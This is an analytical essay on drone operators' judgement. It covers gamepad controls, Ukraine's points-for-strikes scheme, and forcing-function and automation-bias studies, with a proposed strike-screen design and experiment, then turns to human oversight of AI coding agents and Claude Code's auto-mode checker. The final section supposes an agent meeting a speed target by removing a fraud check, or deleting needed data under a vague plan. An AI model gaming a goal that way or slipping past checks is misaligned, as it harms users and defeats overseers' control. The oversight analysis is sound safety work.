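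The most literal form of the "PlayStation" claim, that holding a gamepad makes killing feel like play, has no direct experimental support, though it could still be true. A recruit who has pulled the same trigger thousands of times in games, with no harm to anyone, may have come to associate it with harmless fun. But soldiers also fire rifles at paper and plastic targets many times before they fire at a person, so harmless practice is not unique to gamepads. Beehner and Poltorakov (2026), in *How the Gamification of the Battlefield Is Reshaping War*, note that armies have always looked for ways to overcome the reluctance to kill, including drill, ideology and intoxicants. A test of the claim would have to compare gamepads with the training and equipment they replace, which may have a similar effect.

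Researchers could adapt the ladybird machine to test whether game-like controls make killing feel less serious. Everyone would sit in the same place and watch the same video, but half would use a gamepad and half a plain switch. Some of the insects would have a mark showing that people should spare them. If the gamepad group felt less troubled but spared just as many marked insects, the gamepad would have changed their feelings without harming their judgement.

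### What drone crews see and how they feel

Crews of large military drones may see the people they kill better than a bomber pilot overhead would, even though the crews are often thousands of miles away. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Is Remote Warfare Moral* describes a pilot as up to 8,000 miles from the target but eighteen inches from its image. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of crews who fly the Reaper, a large armed drone, describes a "visual intimacy" through which crews can come to see their targets as human again. In *Drone Pilots*, Rauch and Ansari drew on diaries by US Air Force drone personnel and called the experience "distanciated intimacy".

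An operator can be physically far from a target and still feel close to him. In Milgram's experiments, participants who were further from the victim also saw less of him, but a drone's camera lets a distant crew see a target in detail. A crew that watches a man for days may see him eat with his family before being ordered to strike, and then has to look at what the missile did.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) argues that remoteness can even increase the moral weight of killing. Operators see people up close but can't help them. They also lack the "moral permission" to kill that soldiers usually feel when they are in danger.

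If killing by drone felt like a game, it would probably not distress crews much. The evidence on how much it distresses them is mixed. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* cites a large study in which 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed post-traumatic stress disorder within 24 months, and reports that rates among drone operators match or exceed those in some combat troops. However, Katz and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found fewer symptoms in US Air Force drone operators than in combat soldiers.

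In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) studied 41 Israeli operators, 78 per cent of whom had watched battlefield scenes, and found that their average depression and anxiety scores were well below the levels for a diagnosis. A few operators could still be badly affected when the average is low, and 41 is a small group. The studies also cover different forces, which may use their drones very differently.

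Distress is good evidence against the idea that these operators feel nothing, but even a high rate of it would not show that they judge targets well or catch errors reliably. A crew member may be distressed by a strike because she missed something. Night shifts and overwork can also make people ill, whatever they see on the screen.

Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer and philosopher, writes in *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* (reviewed in The Strategy Bridge) that drone crews are, with some exceptions, "emotionally engaged in their lethal work yet not ravaged by PTSD". He rejects the portrayal of pilots as either gamers or psychological casualties. According to the Independent Institute's summary, he also argues that drones let pilots use their judgement as if they were much closer than they are.

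Chapa's account fits the evidence better than either stereotype, but it mostly concerns Predator and Reaper crews, who have had time to watch their targets. A review from NDU Press (2023) criticizes the book for focusing more on two decades of Air Force experience than on other kinds of remote war that may come, and notes Chapa's concern that weapons with more AI could widen the gaps in human judgement. The general literature also rests on less evidence than it appears to. An essay in War on the Rocks objects that whole books about drone crews have been based on a couple of interviews and a couple of memoirs.

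The small attack drones used in Ukraine give operators a close view for a much shorter time. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) describes footage from one that flew at a Russian soldier in a field. He noticed it only when it had almost reached him, threw his hands above his head and began to run, and then the picture cut out. The pilot could see his panic in real time, but an operator in that position may have only a second or two to tell panic from surrender.

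Designers also should not try to make operators suffer. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) describes two opposite failures. In moral disengagement, a person feels no responsibility for what she does, while in moral injury she takes on more responsibility than is reasonable for one part of a large chain of command. The paper places moral engagement between them and argues that armed forces owe it to their personnel to design interfaces that support it. A screen that showed every death in close-up might prevent moral disengagement but cause moral injury.

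### Ukraine's points for confirmed strikes

The soldier in the field was also worth points. Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, also called ePoints, rewards units for confirmed strikes. Accounts differ on when it began, with dates from 2022 to 2025, but it grew quickly after the government opened an online shop where units could spend their points. It works in four steps:

1. A unit strikes a target and uploads the video to DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battlefield software. The Washington Post reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos.
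2. Specialists at Brave1, a government defence technology agency, check the footage.
3. The unit receives points according to the type of target.
4. It spends them on Brave1 Market, which sells drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment.

The government changes the number of points it awards to suit its priorities. According to *Points for kills*, in early 2025 a unit earned six points for killing a soldier, 20 for damaging a tank and 40 for destroying one, and could exchange 43 points for a large Vampire drone. That September the government doubled the points for killing a soldier, because Russia was attacking with small groups of infantry. Since April 2026 units have earned twice as many points for a drone operator as for an infantryman. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the Defence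 Ministry announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times as many points for a jet-powered attack drone as for the usual propeller-driven one.

These are large rewards. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the market's first year and that the market had delivered more than 774,000 items by November 2026. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) values the National Guard's 1.7 million points at $195 million, or about $115 each. At that rate, the 12 points for an infantryman would buy nearly $1,400 of equipment.

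Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, told The Washington Post that the scheme's philosophy was simple: "The more you destroy, the more you receive." But capturing a Russian soldier now earns ten times as many points as killing one, Mills writes in *How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine*. A unit also earns more for evacuating wounded comrades with a ground robot than for hitting an infantry position.

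### Whether points encourage hasty strikes

Two US Army lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, defend the scheme in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025). Because units have to prove what they hit, they create a record that investigators can later use to look for war crimes. Bird and Lukomski presume that only lawful strikes earn points, which would give units a practical reason to obey the law. But they acknowledge that units might leave out questionable footage or strike on incomplete information to get new equipment. They think the shortage of munitions limits this danger.

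A simple calculation shows how far a shortage can help. Let *s* be the chance that the truck is a valid target, *R* the points for destroying it, *D* the value in points of the drone the operator uses up, and *P* any penalty for a wrong strike. On points alone, a strike pays when

*sR > D + (1 − s)P*

Suppose that *R* is 40 and *D* is 4, which is roughly $460 at the National Guard's rate. With no penalty, the strike gains points on average as long as the truck has more than a 10 per cent chance of being a mortar carrier. Raising that threshold to 90 per cent would take a penalty of 320 points, eight times the reward. The cost of a cheap drone therefore does little to discourage a unit that cares only about points. These figures are invented, and real operators also answer to orders, the law and their own consciences. But public descriptions of the scheme mention rewards rather than deductions,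 so restraint has to come mostly from those other sources.

Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, is more concerned about waste. Units may choose high-scoring targets over more important ones, or send several drones after a target another team has already hit. They may also neglect work that is harder to score, such as repair and reconnaissance. These would be examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal.

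Battlefield rewards also raise legal doubts. The Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* discusses them in connection with "outlawry", the old practice of placing a person outside the law's protection, for instance by putting a price on his head. It notes that both sides have incentive schemes and that Russia pays soldiers cash bonuses for destroying equipment.

In an October 2026 article in *Orbis*, Beehner and Poltorakov argue that the effects of gamification depend on how a country uses it, and that it is not inherently right or wrong. They define it as adding features such as points and leaderboards to activities that did not begin as games. They see Ukraine's programme as a way to harness civic energy for national survival, and contrast it with Russia's Rubicon system, whose financial incentives they say corrode military discipline. Poltorakov is a major in the Ukrainian armed forces, so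 he knows the scheme but also has a side in the war.

### Why the points say little about the gamepad

Ukraine's scheme awards points for what a unit destroys, not for how its pilots steer, so it is not proof of the "PlayStation" warning, even though news reports often describe it as turning war into a video game. A pilot who used a keyboard would earn the same 12 points for killing an infantryman as one with a gamepad. The government could abolish the scheme without taking away the pilots' controllers, or extend it to soldiers who use ordinary rifles.

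Pilots' reward for hitting soldiers doubled in September 2025. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister in charge, said of such changes that "we can see how motivation changes". If he is right, changing the rewards can redirect an operator's attention even when her screen and controls stay the same.

Even the effect of the points is hard to measure. Ukraine recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, but it did not set up a comparison group of units without points. The Washington Post attributes Russia's heavy losses in April partly to the decision to target soldiers and partly to Russia's mass assaults on Ukrainian positions. None of these totals includes strikes that operators decided not to make.

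## Designing and testing interfaces that keep judgement active

A promising principle is to make steering a drone as easy as possible and demand effort only where a decision needs it. Making the drone harder to fly would leave its operator with less attention for the people she is about to kill. Designers use the word "friction" for a step added on purpose to make the user stop or think. Experiments partly support this principle, but some forms of friction do nothing, and others help users reject bad advice but also make them reject more good advice.

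Operators themselves want easy steering. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, cites studies in which operators of reconnaissance drones wanted to "fly the camera", that is, to point it where the mission required and let software handle the aircraft's tilting and turning.

Puscas also warns that the "readily understandable" interface the Pentagon requires should not be taken to mean a simple one. Many specialists believe a tidy screen only hides a system's complexity from its users. To control an autonomous weapon, an operator has to be able to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next and change its course, and a screen with one large button might not allow any of these.

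### A strike screen built on this principle

For the mission against the suspected mortar carrier, the screen might work like this:

1. **Steering.** The operator points the camera with a gamepad and the autopilot does the flying.
2. **Target check.** The software outlines the truck but does not label it. She looks into the truck bed and records what she sees there and how many people are nearby. One of the possible answers is "can't tell".
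3. **Comparison.** The software's label appears beside her answer, along with how often such labels have been right in similar light and cover. If the two disagree, the picture goes to a second person who has seen neither.
4. **Commitment.** She approves the strike with a guarded switch that has no other function. While the drone closes in, the screen shows how long she has left to cancel, which takes one press.

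The interface adds steps only to approving a strike, so refusing one takes no extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. A screen that let the operator approve with a tap but made her type a reason for every rejection would therefore make her more likely to approve.

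Nobody appears to have tested this combination of steps. The operator can tell from even an unlabelled outline that the software has detected something, so the software might have to outline some ordinary vehicles too, which would take up her time. The evidence for the individual steps comes mostly from civilians doing tasks in which nobody could die.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

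The target check is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test of such designs with AI advice. Its 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was wrong on a quarter of the questions because the AI had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

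Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, clicked a button if they wanted the advice, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table gives adjusted averages for finding the right ingredient.

| Measure | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
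| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, although people using them still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The designs did not improve results overall. The averages imply that people gained about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

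The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting. The designs were also unpopular, and when the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most from the forcing designs, yet they preferred the simpler ones. An army that chose interfaces based on soldiers' preferences could easily reject the safer one, just as the soldiers in Cheng's controller study preferred a device that made them slower.

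Making a judgement before seeing the machine's answer also helps only if people keep to that judgement afterwards. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge defendants from witness statements. In the last of three cases, a supposed AI system contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged before seeing its assessment, 66 per cent were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen it. After the first group saw the assessment, only 43 per cent gave the right final verdict. At the equivalent step, 34 per cent of the other group were right, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

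Few people adopted the wrong verdict. Based on the figures, 67 of the 150 appear to have rated the probability of guilt "medium" when they could see the AI's assessment. When an operator is deciding on a strike, similar doubt could protect people near the truck, provided that answering "can't tell" stops the attack.

A more recent experiment exposed another weakness. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The software judged 92.5 per cent of the pairs correctly. In one condition, its answer appeared with the photographs. In another, people answered first and saw the software's answer only if it disagreed with theirs.

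Overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions, but people who answered first did worse when the software was wrong. The published breakdown implies that they caught about 62 per cent of its errors, compared with about 72 per cent when its answer was visible from the start. On 26 per cent of the software's errors, they had made the same mistake, so no warning appeared. On another 12 per cent, they had answered correctly but changed their answer after the software disagreed.

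Shared mistakes are likely wherever the same conditions are hard for people and software. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics for software development, and it applies equally well to targets. Let *b* be the chance that the machine makes an error in a given situation, and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses it. If the reviewer's and the machine's errors are otherwise unrelated, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

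*average(b) × average(t) + covariance(b, t)*

The covariance is positive when the software and the operator tend to err in the same situations. Suppose that half the vehicles are in the open at noon, where the software errs on 5 per cent and the operator misses 10 per cent of its errors. The rest are under trees at dusk, where the figures are 40 and 50 per cent. Errors then get through on 10.25 per cent of vehicles, rather than the 6.75 per cent obtained by multiplying the average rates, because the software makes most of its errors where the operator is most likely to miss them. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence at dusk than at noon, and the screen should not present it as confirmation.

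Other tests of forcing have been discouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias introduced by AI recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People who first had to identify a plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who had to imagine changing one of its steps. Neither group differed significantly from people who answered no extra questions, and after statistical adjustment for differences between participants, the assumptions group ranked lowest for accuracy. Users found the question about changing a step more helpful.

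Asking for a judgement first is still worthwhile for a strike on a parked truck, because it records what the operator saw before the software could influence her. But the record is of little use if she can quietly replace "pipes" with "mortar" once the label appears. Sending any disagreement between her first answer and the label to a second person would preserve the value of that answer.

### Showing the machine's reasons and doubts

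Interfaces can also show the operator why the software made its recommendation. In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, people managed several uncrewed vehicles with help from a software agent that recommended two plans for each mission. Its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight because it did not account for outside information such as the commander's intent. The screen showed basic information about the plans at the lowest of three transparency levels, added the agent's reasoning at the second, and added its projections and uncertainty at the third.

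People made better decisions as the agent's transparency increased, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. They also trusted the agent more. This is one of the better results for designers of military interfaces, because the task resembled supervisory control and the researchers measured decisions as well as opinions. But the agent was wrong three times in eight, which gave people good reason to read its explanations. They might read them less carefully if it were wrong once in a hundred.

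Explanations helped the people looking at meals much less. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed that the main source of carbohydrate was missing. Most people who were shown the advice immediately still followed it. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments, with 731 people in total, that may explain why. In them, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

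This suggests that the strike screen should show a close-up of the truck bed with the supposed mortar tube marked, so that the operator can check the label in a second or two. A paragraph about the features that contributed to the classification would probably take longer to assess than the picture. Puscas notes that explanations can add to an operator's workload in intense combat, when there is little time to read them.

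Numbers can be just as unhelpful. Puscas considers a screen that shows an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target. The operator still has to decide whether 87 per cent is enough and what the other 13 per cent might be, and she may react differently if the screen shows "13% uncertain" instead. In one of the face-matching experiments by Kokje and colleagues, people could ask to see the software's similarity score for two faces. They asked for it on about one pair in eight, apparently when they doubted the software, and were then less likely to follow its advice even when it was right.

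A track record is easier to interpret. If the display reads "Right on 60 of the last 100 vehicles under trees at dusk", the operator can see how the software performs in her present situation, which she needs to know to calibrate her trust in it. But someone has to check those 100 labels afterwards, and a unit that destroys the vehicles may never learn what they were carrying.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), researchers varied the detail in AI advice and the explanations that came with it. These changes affected how often people followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from flawed advice. People overrode the AI on 30.5 per cent of trials. Its advice had been right in about two-thirds of those cases, so overriding it introduced more errors than it corrected. In *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) also describe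 mixed results from remedies for overreliance, some of which seem to make it worse.

### Changing the prompt and planting errors

Varying the look of a warning slowed habituation in the phone experiment by Vance's group, so a strike request should at least look different from a battery notice. Designers could also vary the question, for instance by asking the operator to count the people near the truck one time and to find the nearest building another time. They should not move the controls around, because an operator who has to search for the cancel button loses the main benefit of a familiar layout.

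Training can give operators direct experience of the software's mistakes. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had experienced failures checked more of the evidence behind its later advice, but the experience did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis.

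Warnings have had mixed results. In two experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who received a warning made fewer errors and followed biased recommendations less often. In a third, a general warning did not stop participants from following wrong suggestions while using the AI, but it made them less likely to copy its bias later when they worked alone.

Planted errors can also measure how often an operator catches mistakes, because the trainers know the right answers. But they have to resemble the errors that the software really makes. Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by her miss rate on independently planted errors. If an operator misses 20 per cent of planted errors but 40 per cent of the software's own, the ratio is 2, and the exercise has understated her miss rate on real errors by half. A good score on obvious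 errors, such as a mortar label on a school bus, is little evidence that an operator will notice when the software mislabels irrigation pipes at dusk.

An operator might attack a false target planted on a live weapon screen, so units should confine false targets to simulators, recorded missions and exercises in which the weapon cannot fire. This makes them less useful against boredom on a real shift. Puscas cites a British defence study that suggests relieving that boredom by having operators search for defined objects or explore anomalies. An expert Puscas interviewed thought the work had to be meaningful, and an operator will soon notice if a task exists only to keep her awake.

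### Effort for its own sake

A famous 2007 experiment appeared to support the idea that any obstacle can encourage thought by demanding effort. Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 students three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. One asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the ball costs five. Among students who read the problems in clear type, 90 per cent got at least one wrong, compared with 35 per cent of those who read them in small, faint type.

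Larger experiments did not confirm this. In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment, covering about 7,000 people. Hard-to-read type had no effect on how many problems people solved. Greying out the text on a strike screen would make it harder to read, especially in sunlight, and there is no good reason to expect it to improve decisions.

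The difference may be whether the effort makes the operator examine the scene. An operator who has to say what is in the truck bed must look there, but struggling to read faint type may reveal nothing more about the truck. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because a plain 30-second wait in the meal experiment worked about as well as answering first. However, the photograph stayed on the screen, so people could study it while they waited.

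Useful effort can also become tiresome if the interface requires it every time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of specialists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI graded badly.

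Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest using strong forcing only where it is likely to improve the final decision. For strikes, the software's uncertainty would be a poor guide on its own, because the software can report high confidence when it is wrong about pipes. The screen could also require the full check whenever people are close to the target or the software often fails in similar conditions, and on a random sample of other proposals. But each exception to the full check would teach the operator that some proposals need less attention, so designers should allow few for lethal attacks.

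### When there is no time to think

Delay can kill people too. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *g* the increase in catch rate that a forced check produces, and *L* the harm from one wrong strike. Let *d* be the share of sound strikes that the delay spoils, and *M* the harm from losing one. The check is worth making when

*pgL > (1 − p)dM*

Suppose that 5 per cent of proposals are wrong and the check raises the catch rate by ten percentage points. If the truck is parked and the delay spoils one sound strike in a hundred, the check is worthwhile if a wrong strike is at least about twice as harmful as a lost one. If the target is an incoming missile and the delay spoils half of the sound interceptions, a wrong strike would have to be at least 95 times as harmful as a lost interception. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the same amount of friction cannot suit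 both cases.

Puscas writes that Patriot crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, much less than the minute reported in the British account of the Tornado shootdown. An eight-second question would take up most of those ten seconds. Armies can do some of the thinking earlier, by checking which friendly aircraft are due and matching the software's criteria to the weapons the enemy has.

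On a drone mission, the operator can often answer the questions while the aircraft is on its way. If the aircraft needs 40 seconds to reach the truck and the target check takes eight, the check adds no delay as long as it begins early enough. The screen should therefore show the questions as soon as the truck is clearly visible, rather than when the operator reaches for the switch.

### What officers say they want

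Officers seem to care less about ease of use than the enthusiasm for gamepads might suggest. In a 2021 study, Galliott and Wyatt examined what would lead junior Australian officers to trust autonomous weapons enough to deploy them. Ease of use was less of a barrier than the need for reliable, transparent decision-making and a meaningful way to monitor the system.

The survey also covered specific features, including ways to see who had authorised a robot's actions, what it planned to do and its confidence level, and to confirm that it had interpreted a command correctly. Several of these could go on the strike screen. A map of the planned route, for instance, would show whether the software had identified the right farm to avoid.

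The officers' answers are useful evidence of what would make them willing to deploy a weapon, but not of how well they would supervise it. When the AI was wrong in the meal experiment, people did worst with the designs they trusted most. Officers who ask for a confidence figure may similarly make worse decisions once they have one.

### A test of familiar controls

A good experiment would test people with both familiar and unfamiliar controllers, pair each type with both right and wrong machine advice, and score people's judgement. Researchers could design two handsets that nobody had used before and randomly assign each recruit to practise with one of them for ten hours. Everyone would then take the test with the first handset, which would be familiar to half of them. A second round with the other handset would show whether the result depended on the device. Comparing a gamepad with a joystick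 would not isolate the effect of familiarity, because one may be the better device.

In the test, recruits would search for vehicles and receive recommendations to strike. Some trucks would carry mortars and others pipes. To tell the difference, a recruit would have to steer the camera until she could see into the truck bed. The test needs this step because a controller can hardly affect a judgement that people make from a still picture. The researchers would record steering errors separately, along with where the camera pointed and for how long.

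They would also have to count the sound proposals that people rejected. The main possibilities are as follows.

| Catch rate with the familiar handset | Sound proposals rejected | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Same or fewer | Recruits judge better, as the freed-attention hypothesis predicts |
| Higher | More | Recruits are more suspicious, and may not be judging better |
| Lower | Fewer | Recruits accept more readily, as the lowered-scrutiny hypothesis predicts |
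| Lower | Same or more | Recruits are worse at telling right advice from wrong |
| Same | Same | Easier steering has not changed judgement |

The camera record would help explain a lower catch rate. If recruits with the familiar handset looked into fewer truck beds, they were checking less. If they looked just as often but still approved strikes on pipes, the problem would be how they weighed the picture against the label. The same set-up could compare an ordinary one-tap approval screen with the four-step screen, with everyone using the same handset.

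### How many people the test needs

Suppose that recruits with the unfamiliar handset catch 80 per cent of wrong proposals and the researchers want to detect a fall to 70 per cent with the familiar one. Each recruit sees one wrong proposal. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

*n = 7.84 × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30] / (0.80 − 0.70)²*

*= 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290*

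The terms in brackets measure how much chance variation to expect in each group. The 7.84 reflects the conventions of accepting a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none and requiring an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. With these values, the test would need about 580 recruits. By the same formula, two groups of ten, the same total as the 20 soldiers in the Armaments Center's controller study, could reliably detect only a fall from 80 per cent to about 27 per cent or lower.

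Fully testing the freed-attention hypothesis would take even more people, because it predicts that a familiar handset helps most when flying is hard. The researchers would have to run the comparison in both calm air and gusting wind and check whether the handset's effect differed. Detecting a ten-point difference between the two effects would take about 2,300 people, each shown one wrong proposal.

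Giving each recruit several wrong proposals reduces these numbers, but not in proportion. Some people are consistently more careful than others, so ten answers from one recruit contain less information than one answer from each of ten. If *m* is the number of wrong proposals each person sees and *r* is the correlation between answers from the same person, the number needed in each group is roughly

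*290 × [1 + (m − 1)r] / m*

The face-matching experiment gives a rough idea of *r*. On the scale of Kokje and colleagues' statistical model, consistent differences between people accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The figures below assume an *r* of 0.13.

| Wrong proposals per person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 290 |
| 5 | about 88 |
| 10 | about 63 |
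| 50 | about 43 |

The number would never fall below about 38, however many proposals each person reviewed. Ten proposals per person looks like a reasonable compromise, and an army that trains thousands of drone pilots could provide a total of 126 recruits.

Those ten wrong proposals have to be rare enough to be realistic. If the software errs on 5 per cent of proposals, each recruit must review 200 to see ten errors, which would take an hour and 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. Making half of the proposals wrong would shorten the session to ten minutes, but recruits would soon learn to distrust the software. The longer session would also show whether the catch rate falls with time. Kokje and colleagues kept errors rare, which left only three wrong predictions per person in each condition.

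The researchers would also need many different scenes. In the face-matching experiment, differences between the pairs of photographs explained more than twice as much of the variation as differences between people. If every recruit saw the same ten trucks, the result might depend on those trucks, and recruiting more people would not fix that.

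## What this means for people overseeing AI agents

No army appears to have run that experiment with drone controls, but part of it has now been run with AI agents. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic showed a dangerous proposal to 1,053 people who were supervising an agent and counted how many stopped it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with limited human direction. The best-studied agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write and run software.

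People steer a coding agent by typing ordinary sentences. They have no crosshair to hold steady, so almost all of their work is judgement. If having spare attention were enough to make people scrutinize an agent's work, those who supervise coding agents should be very good at it.

### Four ways to supervise a coding agent

Suppose a developer who runs an online shop asks an agent to fix a slow checkout page. He can use permission prompts, so that the agent shows him a command and waits for his approval before running it. He can ask for a plan and edit, approve or reject it before any work begins. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this as moving the user's oversight from the individual step to the overall strategy. He can also let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Or he can have a second AI model review each proposed action in his place and block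 the dangerous ones.

| Coding agent | Closest counterpart in robot control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Approving each strike | He may approve out of habit |
| Plan approval | Approving the search area and routes before launch | The plan may leave out the step that does the harm |
| Interruption | Cancelling an attack that will otherwise go ahead | He has to be watching |
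| Automated check | Software that keeps a drone out of forbidden areas | He may not know where its limits are |

Some users go further and let the agent keep working until it meets a measurable goal, such as getting a page to respond within a second. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes modes that do this in both Codex and Claude Code. This resembles terminal guidance, because the person picks the target and the software pursues it. But the agent might meet the one-second goal by removing a fraud check.

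Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code's automated check, called auto mode, decides which actions to allow. It allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which developers can undo because they keep earlier versions. For all other actions, a model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If the answer is no, the model reasons about the action at length and makes the final decision. A blocked agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the person.

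The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not lead the model to a bad decision. The strike screen that hides the software's label until the operator has recorded what she sees similarly prevents the label from influencing her judgment. A developer at a permission prompt, by contrast, has usually just read the agent's reasons for proposing the command.

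Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. So many people who supervise these agents now see few permission prompts unless they ask for them. Most of the evidence on how people behave predates the change.

### What experienced users do differently

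Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's habits changed as they used Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

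Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. Users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt. With experience, they let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. In the terms used for supervising robots, they have moved from management by consent to management by exception.

The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people check less as they get comfortable. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, from The Decoder, reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted. Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing context or corrected the agent in 32 per cent of cases. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If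 those shares hold for experienced users, they stop the agent to correct it or add context in about three turns out of a hundred.

We can't tell from this evidence which reading is right, because the study did not measure how often the agent did something worth stopping. Interrupting 9 per cent of turns would be excellent if the agent went wrong in 10 per cent of them, but poor if it went wrong in 40 per cent. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the program's default at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each step. People who found the agent untrustworthy presumably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

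The agent sometimes pauses on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent tends to be uncertain about the things it gets wrong. But like the ground vehicle that requested a takeover, it cannot ask about a problem it has not detected.

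### Why people reject plans but approve commands

By August 2026 users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented.

Most commands are routine, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a 97 per cent approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Users' settings are more revealing. By June, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off entirely.

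Plans probably get more scrutiny because they come once, are written in ordinary language, and concern what the user wants. A developer may have no opinion about a database command, but he will notice if the agent proposes to redesign his checkout page. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, likewise found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

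Still, the 39 per cent rejection rate doesn't show how often users caught bad plans, because a user may reject a sound plan after changing his mind or remembering something he forgot to mention. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what the user expects. In interviews that Shipi Dhanorkar and colleagues published in 2026, some experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would then do. But a plan to "clear out old data" leaves the agent to decide which data is old, and it could delete data the user still needs.

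### The planted command

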